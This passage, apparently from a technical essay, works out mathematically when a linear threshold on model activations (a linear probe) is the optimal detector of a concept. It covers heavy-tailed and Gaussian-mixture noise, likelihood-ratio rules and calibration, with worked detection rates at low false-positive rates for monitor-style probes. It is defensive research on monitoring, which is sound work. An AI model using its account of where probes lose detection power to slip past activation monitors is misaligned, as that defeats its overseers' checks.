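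The theorem assumes Euclidean distance. If distance instead means the largest difference in any one coordinate, an enlargement can shift every coordinate by h at once, so a plane's usual boundary integral is multiplied by the sum of the absolute components of its unit normal. This factor is 1 for an axis-aligned plane and √2 for a two-coordinate diagonal. In the Laplace example, it raises the diagonal's value at an even split from 0.354 to 0.5, the same as the axis-aligned plane's.

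Under this distance, which penalizes tilted boundaries, axis-aligned half-spaces are also optimal for some other distributions. Barthe and Huou give a sufficient condition in *Perimeters, uniform enlargement and high dimensions* (2014). The logistic distribution satisfies it, so these half-spaces are optimal for independent logistic coordinates in every dimension. Under a third distance, the sum of the coordinate differences, the diagonal's boundary measure in the Laplace example would fall to 0.25. *Isoperimetric problem for exponential measure on the plane with l_1-metric* (2016) solves the problem for exponential signals with that distance.

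The right distance depends on the noise. Independent Gaussian noise of equal strength in every coordinate spreads equally in all directions, so the right distance is Euclidean and Bobkov and Houdré's theorem applies.

### Nearly optimal cuts, and where they stop being so

Axis-aligned cuts are exactly optimal at every share only for Gaussians, but they are never far from optimal if the tails are light enough. In *Isoperimetry between exponential and Gaussian*, Barthe, Cattiaux and Roberto study densities proportional to e^(−Φ(|t|)), where Φ(0) = 0, Φ is increasing and convex, and √Φ is concave. Roughly, these distributions have tails between exponential and Gaussian. For each of them, an axis-aligned cut has at most a constant times the noise entropy of a boundary of any other shape, and the constant does not depend on the number of coordinates.

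For Laplace coordinates, Bobkov and Houdré showed earlier that the factor is at most 2√6, or about 4.9. The known improvements at an even split are much smaller. Weighting three coordinates equally lowers the noise entropy from 0.5 to 0.325, and weighting very many equally lowers it to 0.282, because their sum is nearly Gaussian. Neither figure is the lowest possible for its dimension, because planes that weight three or more Laplace coordinates fail the test.

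Whether a rule gains from using more coordinates depends on whether their tails are heavier or lighter than exponential. Consider a rule that returns yes if any of d independent coordinates exceeds a threshold r. When yes is rare, the rule's noise entropy per yes answer is roughly the density of one coordinate at r divided by the probability that it exceeds r. For Laplace coordinates this ratio is 1 at every positive r, so using more coordinates gains almost nothing.

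For Student t coordinates, the ratio is about ν/r when r is large. Spreading the same number of yes answers over more coordinates raises the threshold on each one, which lowers the ratio. With 5 degrees of freedom and a 1% share of yes answers, a threshold on one coordinate has a boundary integral of 0.011. Flagging an extreme value in any of 1,000 coordinates reduces the integral to about 0.003, and it keeps falling as the number of coordinates d grows, so no constant factor can hold in every dimension. *Functional inequalities for heavy tails distributions and application to isoperimetry* (2008) reaches the same conclusion for heavy-tailed distributions in general and derives how the lowest possible boundary integral depends on d.

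Even with light tails, the best rule for very rare events can be nonlinear. Yu (2025), in *Large deviations principle for isoperimetry and its equivalence to nonlinear log-Sobolev inequalities*, studies events whose probability shrinks exponentially as the number of coordinates grows. For log-concave coordinates with tails no heavier than Gaussian, an asymptotically optimal rule applies a function to each coordinate and compares the sum of the results with a threshold. The boundary is a plane if the functions are linear and can be a sphere if they are quadratic.

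### Gaussian mixtures

A signal can also be non-Gaussian because it forms clusters, and planes work better for clusters than for heavy tails. Liehr (2026), in *Cheeger's isoperimetric problem for Gaussian mixtures*, considers two round Gaussian clusters of equal width, with any weights and in any number of dimensions. He lets the share of yes answers vary and minimises the boundary integral divided by the smaller of the yes and no shares. The optimal regions, known as Cheeger sets, are all half-spaces whose boundaries are perpendicular to the line joining the two centres.

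With equal weights, the best plane lies halfway between the centres, and the minimum ratio is √(2/π)·e^(−D²/8), where D is the distance between them. This plane splits the signals evenly, so no other region with an even split can have a smaller boundary integral. If the centres are 2 standard deviations apart, the boundary integral is 0.242 for this plane and 0.399 for a plane through both centres. If one cluster contains the activations with a concept and the other contains those without it, this plane is also the natural threshold for detecting the concept.

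When the clusters have unequal weights, the best plane shifts and may not be unique. Two planes tie for best when the centres are 3 standard deviations apart and the smaller cluster has a weight of about 7.5%.

The problem is harder when the share is fixed. Liehr proves that planes are best among regions that contain at least half of one cluster and at most half of the other. The conjecture that they are best among all regions at every share remains open in two or more dimensions.

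*Isoperimetric and stable sets for log-concave perturbations of Gaussian measures* (Rosales, 2014) covers every share, but for a different departure from the Gaussian. The signals lie in a half-space or a slab, and their density is Gaussian except for a log-concave factor that depends only on the distance from a wall. The best boundary is then a plane perpendicular to the walls, which amounts to a threshold on one of the coordinates that are still Gaussian. A log-concave factor can't make a Gaussian's tails heavy, so this result doesn't cover heavy-tailed signals either.

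## When a linear threshold is the best report of a concept

Unlike the best yes/no report of an activation, the best report of a concept doesn't depend on an assumed noise distribution. Activations have a density p₁(x) when the concept is present and a density p₀(x), the background, when it is absent. All the evidence an activation gives about the concept is in the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x).

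The most informative readout returns yes where Λ(x) exceeds some constant c and no everywhere else. A linear probe is therefore optimal when the activations with Λ(x) > c form a half-space, and heavy tails matter only if they give that region a different shape.

### Why the best rule is a threshold on the likelihood ratio

Two readouts can be combined by tossing a coin, possibly biased, for each input to decide which one to use. The combination's false-positive rate α and detection rate β are weighted averages of the two readouts' rates. Someone who sees both the coin and the answer gets the weighted average of the two readouts' information, and someone who sees only the answer can't get more than that. So for a fixed base rate π, mutual information is a convex function of α and β.

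The pairs (α, β) that some readout can achieve form a convex region, because choosing randomly between two readouts can give any point on the line segment between them. Mullhaupt and Peng (2025) study this region in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, using the miss rate in place of the detection rate. A convex function on such a region is largest at an extreme point, one that is not a mixture of other points, and all extreme points lie on the edge. Swapping yes and no turns the lower edge into the upper one without changing the information, so we need only the upper edge, which has the highest detection rate for each false-positive rate.

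The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 identifies the readouts on that edge. Let L be the region where p₁ > c·p₀, and let G be any region whose false-positive rate is no higher than L's. The difference p₁ − c·p₀ is positive inside L and nowhere else, so its integral over L is at least as large as its integral over G:

β_L − cα_L ≥ β_G − cα_G.

Since α_L ≥ α_G, it follows that β_L ≥ β_G. No region beats L at its own false-positive rate, which completes the proof.

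Suppose the concept is present in half of all inputs. Half of the concept-present activations fall in a region A that contains no background activations, half of the background activations fall in a region C that contains no concept-present ones, and the rest of both groups have the same distribution over a region B. Returning yes only in A gives α = 0 and β = 0.5, which carries 0.31 bits. Returning yes in A and B gives α = 0.5 and β = 1, which also carries 0.31 bits. A fair coin toss between these two rules carries only 0.19 bits, which illustrates the convexity. A complication is that the two best rules use different constants, with c above 1 for the first and below 1 for the second.

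Wherever the best boundary lies, the ratio on it satisfies

c = [(1 − π)/π] · [ℓ(q) − ℓ(α)] / [ℓ(β) − ℓ(q)], with ℓ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where q is the overall share of yes answers. This is generally not the constant that gives the fewest errors, which is (1 − π)/π. Take the Gaussian score from earlier, centred on +1 or −1, and let the concept occur in 1% of inputs. A threshold of 2.30 makes the fewest errors, but it detects only about 10% of cases and carries 0.005 bits. The most informative threshold is about 0.57, which detects 67% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5.9% and carries 0.018 bits.

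Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of errors, which also leads to a likelihood-ratio rule. The constant is different, and the background is reweighted if some kinds of traffic count for more than others. Whether we maximise information or minimise weighted error therefore affects the threshold but not the kind of rule we need.

Mullhaupt and Peng also note that an invertible transformation of the data leaves the achievable region unchanged. If we squashed every coordinate of an activation until its tails were Gaussian, the best possible readout would be exactly as good as before, but planes would become curved surfaces. Heavy tails alone can therefore make a flat boundary the wrong choice, but they don't limit how well a readout can detect a concept.

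Even the best yes/no rule may lose much of the information that the unthresholded score carries about the concept. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues) shows that when a signal carries only a little information I about a binary variable, a quantizer can keep a constant fraction of it with a number of levels proportional to log(1/I). Some distributions require that many levels, so two levels can keep only a small part of the information.

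### How many cuts a single score needs

A likelihood-ratio rule on a single score can require several cuts, with yes and no alternating between them. Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *On Binary Quantizer For Maximizing Mutual Information*, study this one-dimensional case, where a receiver turns a noisy number into a yes or no about a binary input. They set the derivative of the mutual information with respect to each cut point to zero and find that every cut point has the same likelihood ratio at the optimum. They also show that cutting at every point with that ratio is at least as good as cutting at only some of them.

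If the ratio strictly rises or falls with the score, only one point can have any given ratio, so one cut is enough. *Single-bit Quantization's Capacity of Binary-input Continuous-output Channels* (2020) uses the common ratio to search for the best rule by varying a single number instead of choosing several cut points separately. When the base rate can also vary, the most informative one always lies between 36.8% and 63.2%. This could matter to someone assembling a test set, but not to someone monitoring real traffic, who can't choose the base rate.

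The best ratio isn't always unique. A preprint, *On the Uniqueness of Binary Quantizers for Maximizing Mutual Information* (2020), claimed it was, but Nguyen and Nguyen drop the claim in the journal version. They prove uniqueness only under an extra condition and give a procedure that finds all the local optima and compares them. The example with regions A, B and C shows why uniqueness can fail without that condition. Its two best rules tie by symmetry, and they would still tie if we smoothed the densities slightly and symmetrically.

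Suppose the concept shifts the score, so that its density changes from f(s) to f(s − θ) with θ > 0. Nguyen and Nguyen show that a single threshold is enough if f is strictly log-concave, meaning that the slope of ln f always decreases. The slope of the log-likelihood ratio is the slope of ln f at s − θ minus its slope at s, which is positive because s − θ lies to the left of s, where the slope is larger. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, state that the likelihood ratio never falls as s increases, whatever the size of the shift, if and only if f is log-concave.

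Gaussian, logistic and Laplace densities are log-concave. Log-concave tails decay at least exponentially, which rules out Student t and Cauchy densities. For these two, the ratio eventually falls back towards 1 as the score grows, so an extreme score is weaker evidence than a moderately high one. Nguyen and Nguyen's extension to strictly log-convex densities does not cover heavy-tailed densities on the whole line, because no density there is log-convex. It would have to be constant or rise without limit in at least one direction.

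A score can also fail the condition without heavy tails. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (2025) proves that log-concave functions have a single peak, so a score whose background forms two separate clusters fails the condition even if each cluster is Gaussian. For some shifts, the ratio will then fall as the score rises.

### Two Gaussians with the same covariance

With many coordinates, the likelihood ratio also has to depend on the activation through one weighted sum. The classic case is a Gaussian background with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ, where the concept moves the mean to μ₁ and leaves the covariance alone. Each log-density contains the term −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which cancels when we take the difference, and what remains is

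ln Λ(x) = w·x − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀), with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

The log-likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so some plane perpendicular to the weight vector w is optimal for each base rate and each weighting of the two kinds of error.

The direction w can differ from the direction between the two means. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the concept raises the first by 2 and doesn't affect the second. At a base rate of one half, a threshold on the first coordinate alone gives 0.37 bits of information about the concept. The second coordinate carries no information about the concept by itself, but subtracting 0.8 times it from the first removes much of the first's noise. These weights, (1, −0.8), are optimal up to scale and raise the information to 0.72 bits. A linear probe can thus do badly because its direction is wrong,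 even when another plane is the best possible boundary.

### A heavy-tailed signal on a Gaussian background

In the Gaussian case the concept adds the same vector every time. A real concept is more likely to vary in strength: a prompt can be slightly or blatantly malicious. Suppose that the background is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and that the concept adds a random amount a ≥ 0 along a fixed direction v, independently of the background. For one particular amount, the equal-covariance formula gives a likelihood ratio of exp(as − a²k/2), where

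s = vᵀΣ⁻¹x and k = vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The density of concept-present activations is the average of the densities for the different amounts, so the overall likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = E[exp(as − a²k/2)],

where E is the average over a. Only s depends on the activation, and s is a linear score. Since a is never negative, every term in the average stays the same or rises as s rises, so Λ rises too. A threshold on s is therefore the best yes/no rule.

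This argument holds however heavy the tails of a are. For example, a could follow the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, whose mean is infinite, and the average in the formula would still be finite because no term exceeds exp(s²/(2k)). Both the concept-present activations and the activations as a whole would have enormous outliers, but a plane would still be exactly optimal because the outliers lie on the side where the answer is already yes. This matters for interpreting kurtosis, because a kurtosis computed over all inputs doesn't show whether the outliers come from the concept or the background.

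The same reasoning applies to concepts that are a matter of degree. Suppose every activation contains some amount θ along v, positive or negative, and we count the concept as present when θ exceeds a fixed level. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that if we observe θ plus independent noise with a log-concave density, a higher observation shifts our beliefs towards higher θ, whatever the distribution of θ. Gaussian noise has a log-concave density, so the probability that θ exceeds the level rises with s, and one threshold on s is again optimal. For example, a linear boundary could be enough for a probe for positive sentiment even if the amounts are heavy-tailed in both directions, provided that negative amounts mean negative sentiment.

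Log-concave noise can replace Gaussian noise throughout for a single score, but not for several coordinates. Suppose the coordinates are independent, each with Laplace density ½e^(−|x|), and the concept raises each by 1. Each coordinate then contributes |x| − |x − 1| to the log-likelihood ratio, which rises from −1 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is constant outside that range. The activation (5, −0.5) has a log-likelihood ratio of 0, while (1, 1) has a ratio of 2, even though its coordinates have the smaller sum. Gaussian noise avoids this because each extra unit along a given coordinate changes the log-likelihood ratio by the same amount.

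### Amounts of either sign

The argument for a plane breaks down if the concept can push activations either way along v. If it adds +A or −A with equal probability, the formula becomes

Λ = e^(−A²k/2) · cosh(As),

which rises with the size of s and ignores its sign. The best rule returns yes at both ends of the scale.

A single threshold can be very poor when a concept can move the score in either direction. Suppose the background score has a variance of 1, the concept adds +3 or −3, and the base rate is one half. Two cuts, at about ±1.8, carry 0.55 bits about whether the concept is present. The best single cut carries 0.19 bits, because it misses nearly all the cases on one side. Heavy tails do not cause this loss, since both groups have Gaussian noise and the amounts the concept adds are bounded.

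For any other distribution of amounts, Λ is still an average of exponentials in s, so it is convex in s. The scores with Λ ≤ c therefore form an interval, and the best rule needs at most two cuts. If any share of the amounts is negative, Λ eventually rises at the lower end as well, so a second cut always helps, though how much depends on how common the negative amounts are. If the concept adds +3 in 99% of cases and −3 in the other 1%, the lower cut sits near −3.0 and catches about half of the negative cases, or 0.5% of all concept-present inputs, which few people would consider enough reason to replace a linear probe.

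The concept might also add vectors that point in quite different directions, as when a probe for cyberattacks has to catch several unrelated kinds. If the background is Gaussian and the added vector is independent of it, Λ is a convex function of the whole activation, so the *no* region is convex. With two possible directions, this region typically looks like the overlap of two half-spaces, a wedge with a rounded corner. Two linear probes joined by "or" can approximate it much more closely than a single linear probe can.

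### Unequal covariances

If both groups are Gaussian but their covariances Σ₀ and Σ₁ differ, the log-likelihood ratio keeps the quadratic term ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x, and its level sets are curved surfaces such as ellipsoids and hyperboloids. A readout of a single score then has two thresholds instead of one. If the concept widens the spread of scores, scores outside the two thresholds indicate that it is present. If it narrows the spread, scores between them do, and a very high score is evidence against the concept.

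How much information a plane loses compared with the best rule depends on whether the evidence comes mostly from the shift in the mean or from the change in spread. Suppose the background score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the concept raises both to 2. At a base rate of one half, the best rule reports the concept when the score is below −3.0 or above 1.67, and it carries 0.260 bits, against 0.258 for the best single threshold. The lower cut adds little, even though the standard deviation doubles, because few activations of either kind score below −3.0.

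In many dimensions, however, small differences in spread can add up. If an activation has 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean zero whether or not the concept is present, and the concept raises each variance by 10%, a threshold on the activation's squared length carries about 0.4 bits about the concept. The variance of any linear score also changes by only 10%, and its mean stays at zero, so its best threshold carries less than 0.001 bits. Correlated coordinates would weaken this effect because they provide fewer independent measurements of the variance, and rescaling the activations to constant length would remove it. Still, the example shows that a Gaussian shape alone doesn't make linear probes optimal.

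### The right boundary with the wrong probabilities

A logistic-regression probe bases its probabilities on the assumption that the log-odds of the concept are exactly linear in the score:

ln Λ + ln(π/(1 − π)) = λs + b.

For a threshold on the probe's score to be optimal, the likelihood ratio only has to rise with the score, along a curve of any shape. A probe can therefore have the best possible boundary and still be badly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities don't match how often the concept is present.

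If the background's upper tail along s is heavier than exponential, the log-odds can't be exactly linear in s with a positive slope λ. Linear log-odds would require the concept-present density to be the background density multiplied by e^(λs) and a constant, but the integral of that product is infinite for every λ > 0, so it can't be a probability density. For a Student t background with 5 degrees of freedom and a slope of 0.1, the product falls until the score reaches about 60 and then grows without limit. This matters little, because only about one background score in 80 million is that high. But with a slope of 2, as in the example with Gaussians at ±1, the product rises at every score, so exactly linear log-odds aren't a reasonable approximation even over the bulk of the data.

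A single threshold can be optimal for that same background. If the concept-present density is the Student t density times 2/(1 + e^(−s)), it integrates to 1 by symmetry, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0 toward 2 as s increases. Thresholding s is then equivalent to thresholding the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of one half, though, the probability that the concept is present never exceeds two thirds, whereas a logistic probe with any positive slope would give a probability near 1 at sufficiently high scores.

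A straight line fitted to the log-odds at moderate scores can also err the other way, by understating the evidence at high scores. If the background score is Gaussian with variance 1 and the concept adds an amount from the positive half of a standard Cauchy distribution, the log-odds eventually grow roughly as s²/2, where s is the score. At a base rate of one half, they are about 3 at a score of 3 and about 15 at a score of 6. A threshold on the score is still exactly optimal in this case.

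Neither error requires a different boundary. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing function of the score can correct the probabilities, and any such function keeps the boundary a flat plane. The numerical cut-off must change with the curve. A cut-off of 0.5 on miscalibrated probabilities generally puts the plane in the wrong place, even if its direction is right.

The log-odds can also be exactly linear when the activations as a whole have heavy tails. Suppose scores over all inputs follow a Student t distribution, and an input with score s has the concept with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λs)). A logistic probe is then perfectly calibrated and has the best boundary. For inputs without the concept, the upper tail is the Student t tail multiplied by a factor that shrinks like e^(−λs), so it decays exponentially even though the overall distribution does not. Nearly all extremely high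 scores therefore belong to inputs with the concept.

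## What a linear threshold loses when the background is heavy-tailed

When only the concept has heavy tails, its outliers fall in the region already classified as positive, so a linear threshold can still be optimal. A heavy-tailed background produces extreme scores even when the concept is absent, so an extreme score can be weaker evidence for the concept than a moderate one. How much a linear threshold loses in this case depends mostly on how strict it is. In high dimensions, the loss also depends on whether the coordinates of an activation become extreme together or separately.

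### Two Student t classes

Suppose that activations with and without the concept both follow a multivariate Student t distribution with ν degrees of freedom in d dimensions, and that the concept only moves the centre. The two classes then have equal shape, so we can rescale the axes until both have a scale of 1 in every direction. (For a Student t, the standard deviation is larger than the scale, and it is infinite if ν is 2 or less.) Let D₀ be the distance from an activation x to the background's centre and D₁ its distance to the concept's centre. Each density is proportional to (1 + D²/ν)^(−(ν+d)/2), so the likelihood ratio is

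Λ(x) = [(ν + D₀²)/(ν + D₁²)]^((ν+d)/2).

The best readout returns yes where Λ exceeds a constant c. Raising both sides to the power 2/(ν + d) gives

ν + D₀² > k(ν + D₁²), with k = c^(2/(ν+d)).

If c = 1, then k = 1 and the condition is D₀ > D₁, so the readout returns yes when the activation is nearer to the concept's centre. The boundary is the plane halfway between the centres.

If c is above 1, the terms in |x|² no longer cancel. Put the background's centre at the origin and the concept's at δ. Completing the square gives

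|x − kδ/(k − 1)|² < k|δ|²/(k − 1)² − ν.

The *yes* region is now a ball centred on the line through the two class centres, beyond the concept's centre. An activation far enough out in the concept's direction lies outside the ball on the far side, so the best answer is *no*. In the original coordinates the ball is an ellipsoid. If c is below 1, the *no* region is a ball instead, on the background's side.

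The ball shrinks as c rises and eventually vanishes, because the likelihood ratio has a maximum. In one dimension with ν = 5 and centres 2 apart, the ratio never exceeds 13.5. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the ratio has no upper bound.

The rule with the fewest errors has c = (1 − π)/π, where π is the base rate. When π = 1/2, c is 1 and the midpoint plane makes the fewest errors, however heavy the tails are. If the concept is rarer or false positives carry a higher penalty, the best c is above 1 and the best boundary is curved.

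### How far Fisher's rule stays optimal

Statisticians call the midpoint rule Fisher's linear discriminant. It computes the score δᵀS⁻¹x, where the matrix S describes the classes' common shape, and cuts halfway between the two centres. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, credit Fang and Anderson (1990) with showing that Fisher's rule is still optimal for elliptical distributions. The density of an elliptical distribution depends only on the squared distance from its centre, measured with a fixed shape matrix. Zhuang and Feng (2025) repeat the optimality statement in *Spatial Sign based Direct Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis for High Dimensional Data*.

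Both papers assume equal base rates, and the result needs that assumption. With equal base rates, the more probable class is the one with the higher density at x. If the two densities have the same form and fall with distance from their centres, that is the class with the nearer centre. This argument doesn't cover unequal base rates. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Closed-form fractional radial links for elliptical Mahalanobis discriminant analysis*, lists the full conditions under which the classical Gaussian rule has the lowest possible error rate: equal base rates, equal shapes and a common, strictly decreasing density.

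Heavy tails can still make the concept harder to detect. In one of Cai and Liu's simulations with 100 coordinates, Fisher's rule with the true parameters misclassified 16.6% of Gaussian test samples and 21.5% of Student t samples with 5 degrees of freedom. Because the classes were of equal size, a curved boundary would not remedy that increase.

*Robust Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation and its Application* (2025) gives a different argument for the optimality of Fisher's rule, one that compares linear rules only with one another. For an elliptical distribution, the score along any direction has the same distribution once we divide it by its scale. A linear rule's error rate therefore depends on how far apart the two classes' scores are in units of that scale, and the direction S⁻¹δ maximizes this distance. This holds at every false-positive rate, so Fisher's direction is the best one for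 a linear probe at any base rate. The argument doesn't show that a flat decision boundary is better than a spherical one.

Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, makes the stronger claim that, for unequal base rates, the best rule adds the logarithm of the base-rate ratio to Fisher's linear score and thresholds the sum at zero. This is true for Gaussians with the right scaling, but not for elliptical distributions in general. The proof replaces the difference between the two log-densities with half the difference between the squared distances, which is only valid if the density is Gaussian.

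A one-dimensional example refutes the claim. Let the classes be Cauchy distributions (Student t with ν = 1) with unit scale and centres at −1 and +1, and let the concept occur in 10% of inputs. The proposed rule returns yes when 2x exceeds ln 9, or x > 1.10. It flags 14% of the background and misses 53% of the concept, for an overall error rate of 18%. Always answering no would have an error rate of 10%, the lowest possible, because the likelihood ratio never reaches the 9 needed to justify a yes. The mistake doesn't affect Feng's later theorems on robust linear rules, which assume equal base rates.

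Even with equal base rates, these results are about errors, not information. Suppose each class is an equal mixture of a very narrow and a very wide Gaussian around its own centre, which makes it elliptical with a decreasing density. The midpoint plane is right only about half the time on points from the wide Gaussians, so it carries only 0.19 bits about the concept, like the coin toss in the earlier example with regions A, B and C. A readout that returns yes only near the concept's centre makes just as many errors but carries 0.31 bits.

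### The Cauchy example

The same two Cauchy distributions show how the loss from a linear threshold grows as the threshold becomes stricter. With one coordinate x, the likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = (x² + 2x + 2)/(x² − 2x + 2).

The likelihood ratio is 1 at x = 0, rises to a maximum of 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) at x = √2, and falls back towards 1 as x increases further. By the result in *On the Uniqueness of Binary Quantizers for Maximizing Mutual Information*, the best binary readout cuts at every score where the ratio equals a chosen value. For any value between 1 and 5.83 there are two such scores, and their product is always 2.

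A single threshold must be set at 30.8 to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. It then detects only 1.07% of the concept-present inputs, barely more than the 1% of background inputs it flags. The best interval at the same false-positive rate, from 1.31 to 1.53, detects 5.8%. The table compares the two at other false-positive rates and also includes a single threshold on Gaussian scores with the same centres and variance 1.

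| False-positive rate | Cauchy, single threshold | Cauchy, best interval | Gaussian, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 91% |
| 10% | 24% | 47% | 76% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 27% | 64% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.58% | 14% |

At a 25% false-positive rate, the best interval is everything above zero, so a single threshold loses nothing. At 10%, the threshold misses half of what the best interval detects. At 1%, most of the gap between the Cauchy and Gaussian columns comes from the ceiling on the Cauchy likelihood ratio rather than from linearity. Because of that ceiling, no readout of this score can have a detection rate more than 5.83 times its false-positive rate.

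Using a lower threshold and discarding most of its alerts at random detects more than the strict threshold of 30.8. A threshold of 0.69 flags 17% of the background and 60% of the concept-present inputs. Keeping a random 1 in 17 of these alerts lowers the false-positive rate to 1% and the detection rate to 3.5%, which is still more than three times the detection rate at 30.8. The lower threshold does better because most of its alerts have scores near the peak of the likelihood ratio.

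Measured in bits, the loss can look negligible. The information a readout carries about a rare concept is nearly proportional to the base rate, so we can divide by the base rate to get bits per occurrence. As the base rate approaches zero, this becomes

β log₂(β/α) + (1 − β) log₂((1 − β)/(1 − α)),

where α is the false-positive rate and β the detection rate. The best single threshold is at about 0.12 and gives 0.799 bits per occurrence. The best interval runs from about 0.17 to 12 and gives 0.811 bits, so the linear rule loses only 1.5%.

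But both of these readouts flag at least 20% of the background. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the interval gives 0.080 bits per occurrence and the single threshold only 0.00003. The loss in bits is small only if we can choose the threshold that maximises them. A monitor that must keep false alarms rare can't use that threshold, so the detection rate at its permitted false-positive rate is a more useful figure.

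The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case because its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. For a Student's t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, unit scale and the same centres, a single threshold detects 11.5% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the best interval, from about 2 to 3, detects 13%. If the activation had only one coordinate, few people would replace a linear probe for that difference.

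### Dividing by the squared length

Additional coordinates can make the loss much larger, even if the concept doesn't shift any of them. Take the multivariate Student t classes again and put the origin at the midpoint, so that the centres are at −δ/2 and +δ/2. The squared distances are then

D₀² = |x|² + |δ|²/4 + x·δ and D₁² = |x|² + |δ|²/4 − x·δ.

The likelihood ratio depends on the activation only through

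r(x) = x·δ / (ν + |δ|²/4 + |x|²),

and it always rises with r. Thresholding r is therefore exactly optimal. The numerator is the usual linear score. In many dimensions |x|² is far larger than the other two terms of the denominator, so r is roughly the linear score divided by the squared length of the activation.

The reason is that all the coordinates of a Student t vector share a random scale, τ. Given τ, the classes are Gaussian with variance τ² in every direction, and the log-likelihood ratio is x·δ/τ². With thousands of coordinates, |x|²/d is a very accurate estimate of τ². The optimal rule uses this estimate to give a high score less weight when the activation is noisy. A linear probe can't make that adjustment, because it classifies two activations with the same score identically, whatever their lengths.

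For a concrete case, let ν = 5 and let the centres be 2 units of scale apart. If there are so many coordinates that the length reveals τ almost exactly, the detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1% are:

- 11.5% for a threshold on the linear score;
- 31% for the same score divided by the activation's length;
- 36% for the score divided by the squared length, which is optimal.

The linear figure is the same as with one coordinate because the distribution of the score along δ hasn't changed. The best possible figure rises from 13% to 36%, close to the 37% for Gaussians with variance 1. Nearly all the increase comes from coordinates that the concept doesn't shift.

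The optimal boundary in this case looks almost flat. With 1,000 coordinates and a required likelihood ratio of 10, the yes region is a ball with a radius of about 436. A typical activation lies about 34 from the origin. Over that distance the boundary bends away from a plane by about 1.3, which matters because the centres are only 2 apart.

Normalising activations to constant length before training a linear probe divides the score by the length once. This recovers most of the loss here, but it is not quite the right correction, because a threshold on the normalised score gives a cone in the original space and the optimal boundary is a sphere. At a threshold of zero, where the boundary is the midpoint plane, all three rules agree because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

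These figures assume that we subtract the midpoint and rescale the axes before measuring the length. Ordinary normalisation usually does neither. If a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest, the raw length depends mostly on those few and may be a poor estimate of the noise that affects the probe score. Normalisation also discards any evidence about the concept in the length, as in the earlier example where the concept raised every variance by 10%.

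Houdouin, Jonckheere and Pascal (2023), in *FEMDA*, arrive at a similar rule without assuming a Student t distribution. They let every observation have its own unknown scale and average over the possible scales with a prior proportional to 1/τ², where τ² is the factor that multiplies the covariance. The form of the density then drops out. For two classes of equal shape, their formula reduces to a log-likelihood ratio of

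(d/2) ln(D₀²/D₁²),

which is the Student t formula with ν set to zero. In high dimension ν is negligible next to the squared distances, and Houdouin and colleagues conclude that rules based on the Student t come very close to theirs there. The exact degrees of freedom may therefore matter little for choosing the rule, even though they matter a great deal for how much a linear threshold loses.

### Coordinates that become extreme separately

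A shared scale makes all the coordinates of an activation large at once. Suppose instead that the coordinates are independent, each with a Student t distribution of unit scale, and that the concept shifts coordinate i by a small amount θᵢ. Each coordinate on its own is as heavy-tailed as before, but an extreme value in one no longer suggests that the others are noisy, so the activation's length is much less useful.

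The log-likelihood ratio is now a sum over coordinates. For small shifts, coordinate i contributes about

θᵢ · (ν + 1)xᵢ/(ν + xᵢ²).

In a linear rule, each coordinate would contribute a multiple of θᵢxᵢ. The optimal contribution is also roughly proportional to θᵢxᵢ near zero, but it stops growing at xᵢ = √ν and then shrinks. With 5 degrees of freedom, the factor that multiplies θᵢ is 1 at xᵢ = 1, peaks at 1.34 near 2.2, and falls to 0.57 at 10 and 0.06 at 100. The optimal rule therefore damps extreme coordinates before adding them up, whereas in a linear sum a coordinate of 100 counts a hundred times as much as a coordinate of 1 with the same weight.

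If many coordinates contribute, both sums are nearly Gaussian, and one number is enough to compare them: the squared separation, which is the squared difference between the two classes' mean scores divided by the variance of the score. For the linear rule, each coordinate has variance ν/(ν − 2), so with the best weights the squared separation is

Σθᵢ² · (ν − 2)/ν.

For the damped sum, the shift θᵢ changes the mean of the factor (ν + 1)xᵢ/(ν + xᵢ²) by about θᵢ(ν + 1)/(ν + 3), and the factor's variance is also (ν + 1)/(ν + 3). The squared separation is therefore

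Σθᵢ² · (ν + 1)/(ν + 3).

Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction that the linear rule keeps:

(ν − 2)(ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 1)) = 1 − 6/(ν(ν + 1)).

The loss falls quickly as ν rises. At ν = 2 and below, the variance is infinite and the linear rule keeps nothing. The table also includes a cruder rule that replaces each coordinate with its sign before taking the weighted sum. The last two columns assume the optimal rule has a separation of 2, which gives it a 37% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.37 bits of information at equal base rates.

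| Degrees of freedom | Kept by the linear rule | Kept by signs alone | Linear detection rate at 1% false positives | Linear rule, bits at equal base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 18% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 30% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 35% | 0.35 |

With 3 degrees of freedom, using only the signs of the values works better than a linear sum of the full values. With 5, the linear sum works slightly better, and with 10 it is close to optimal.

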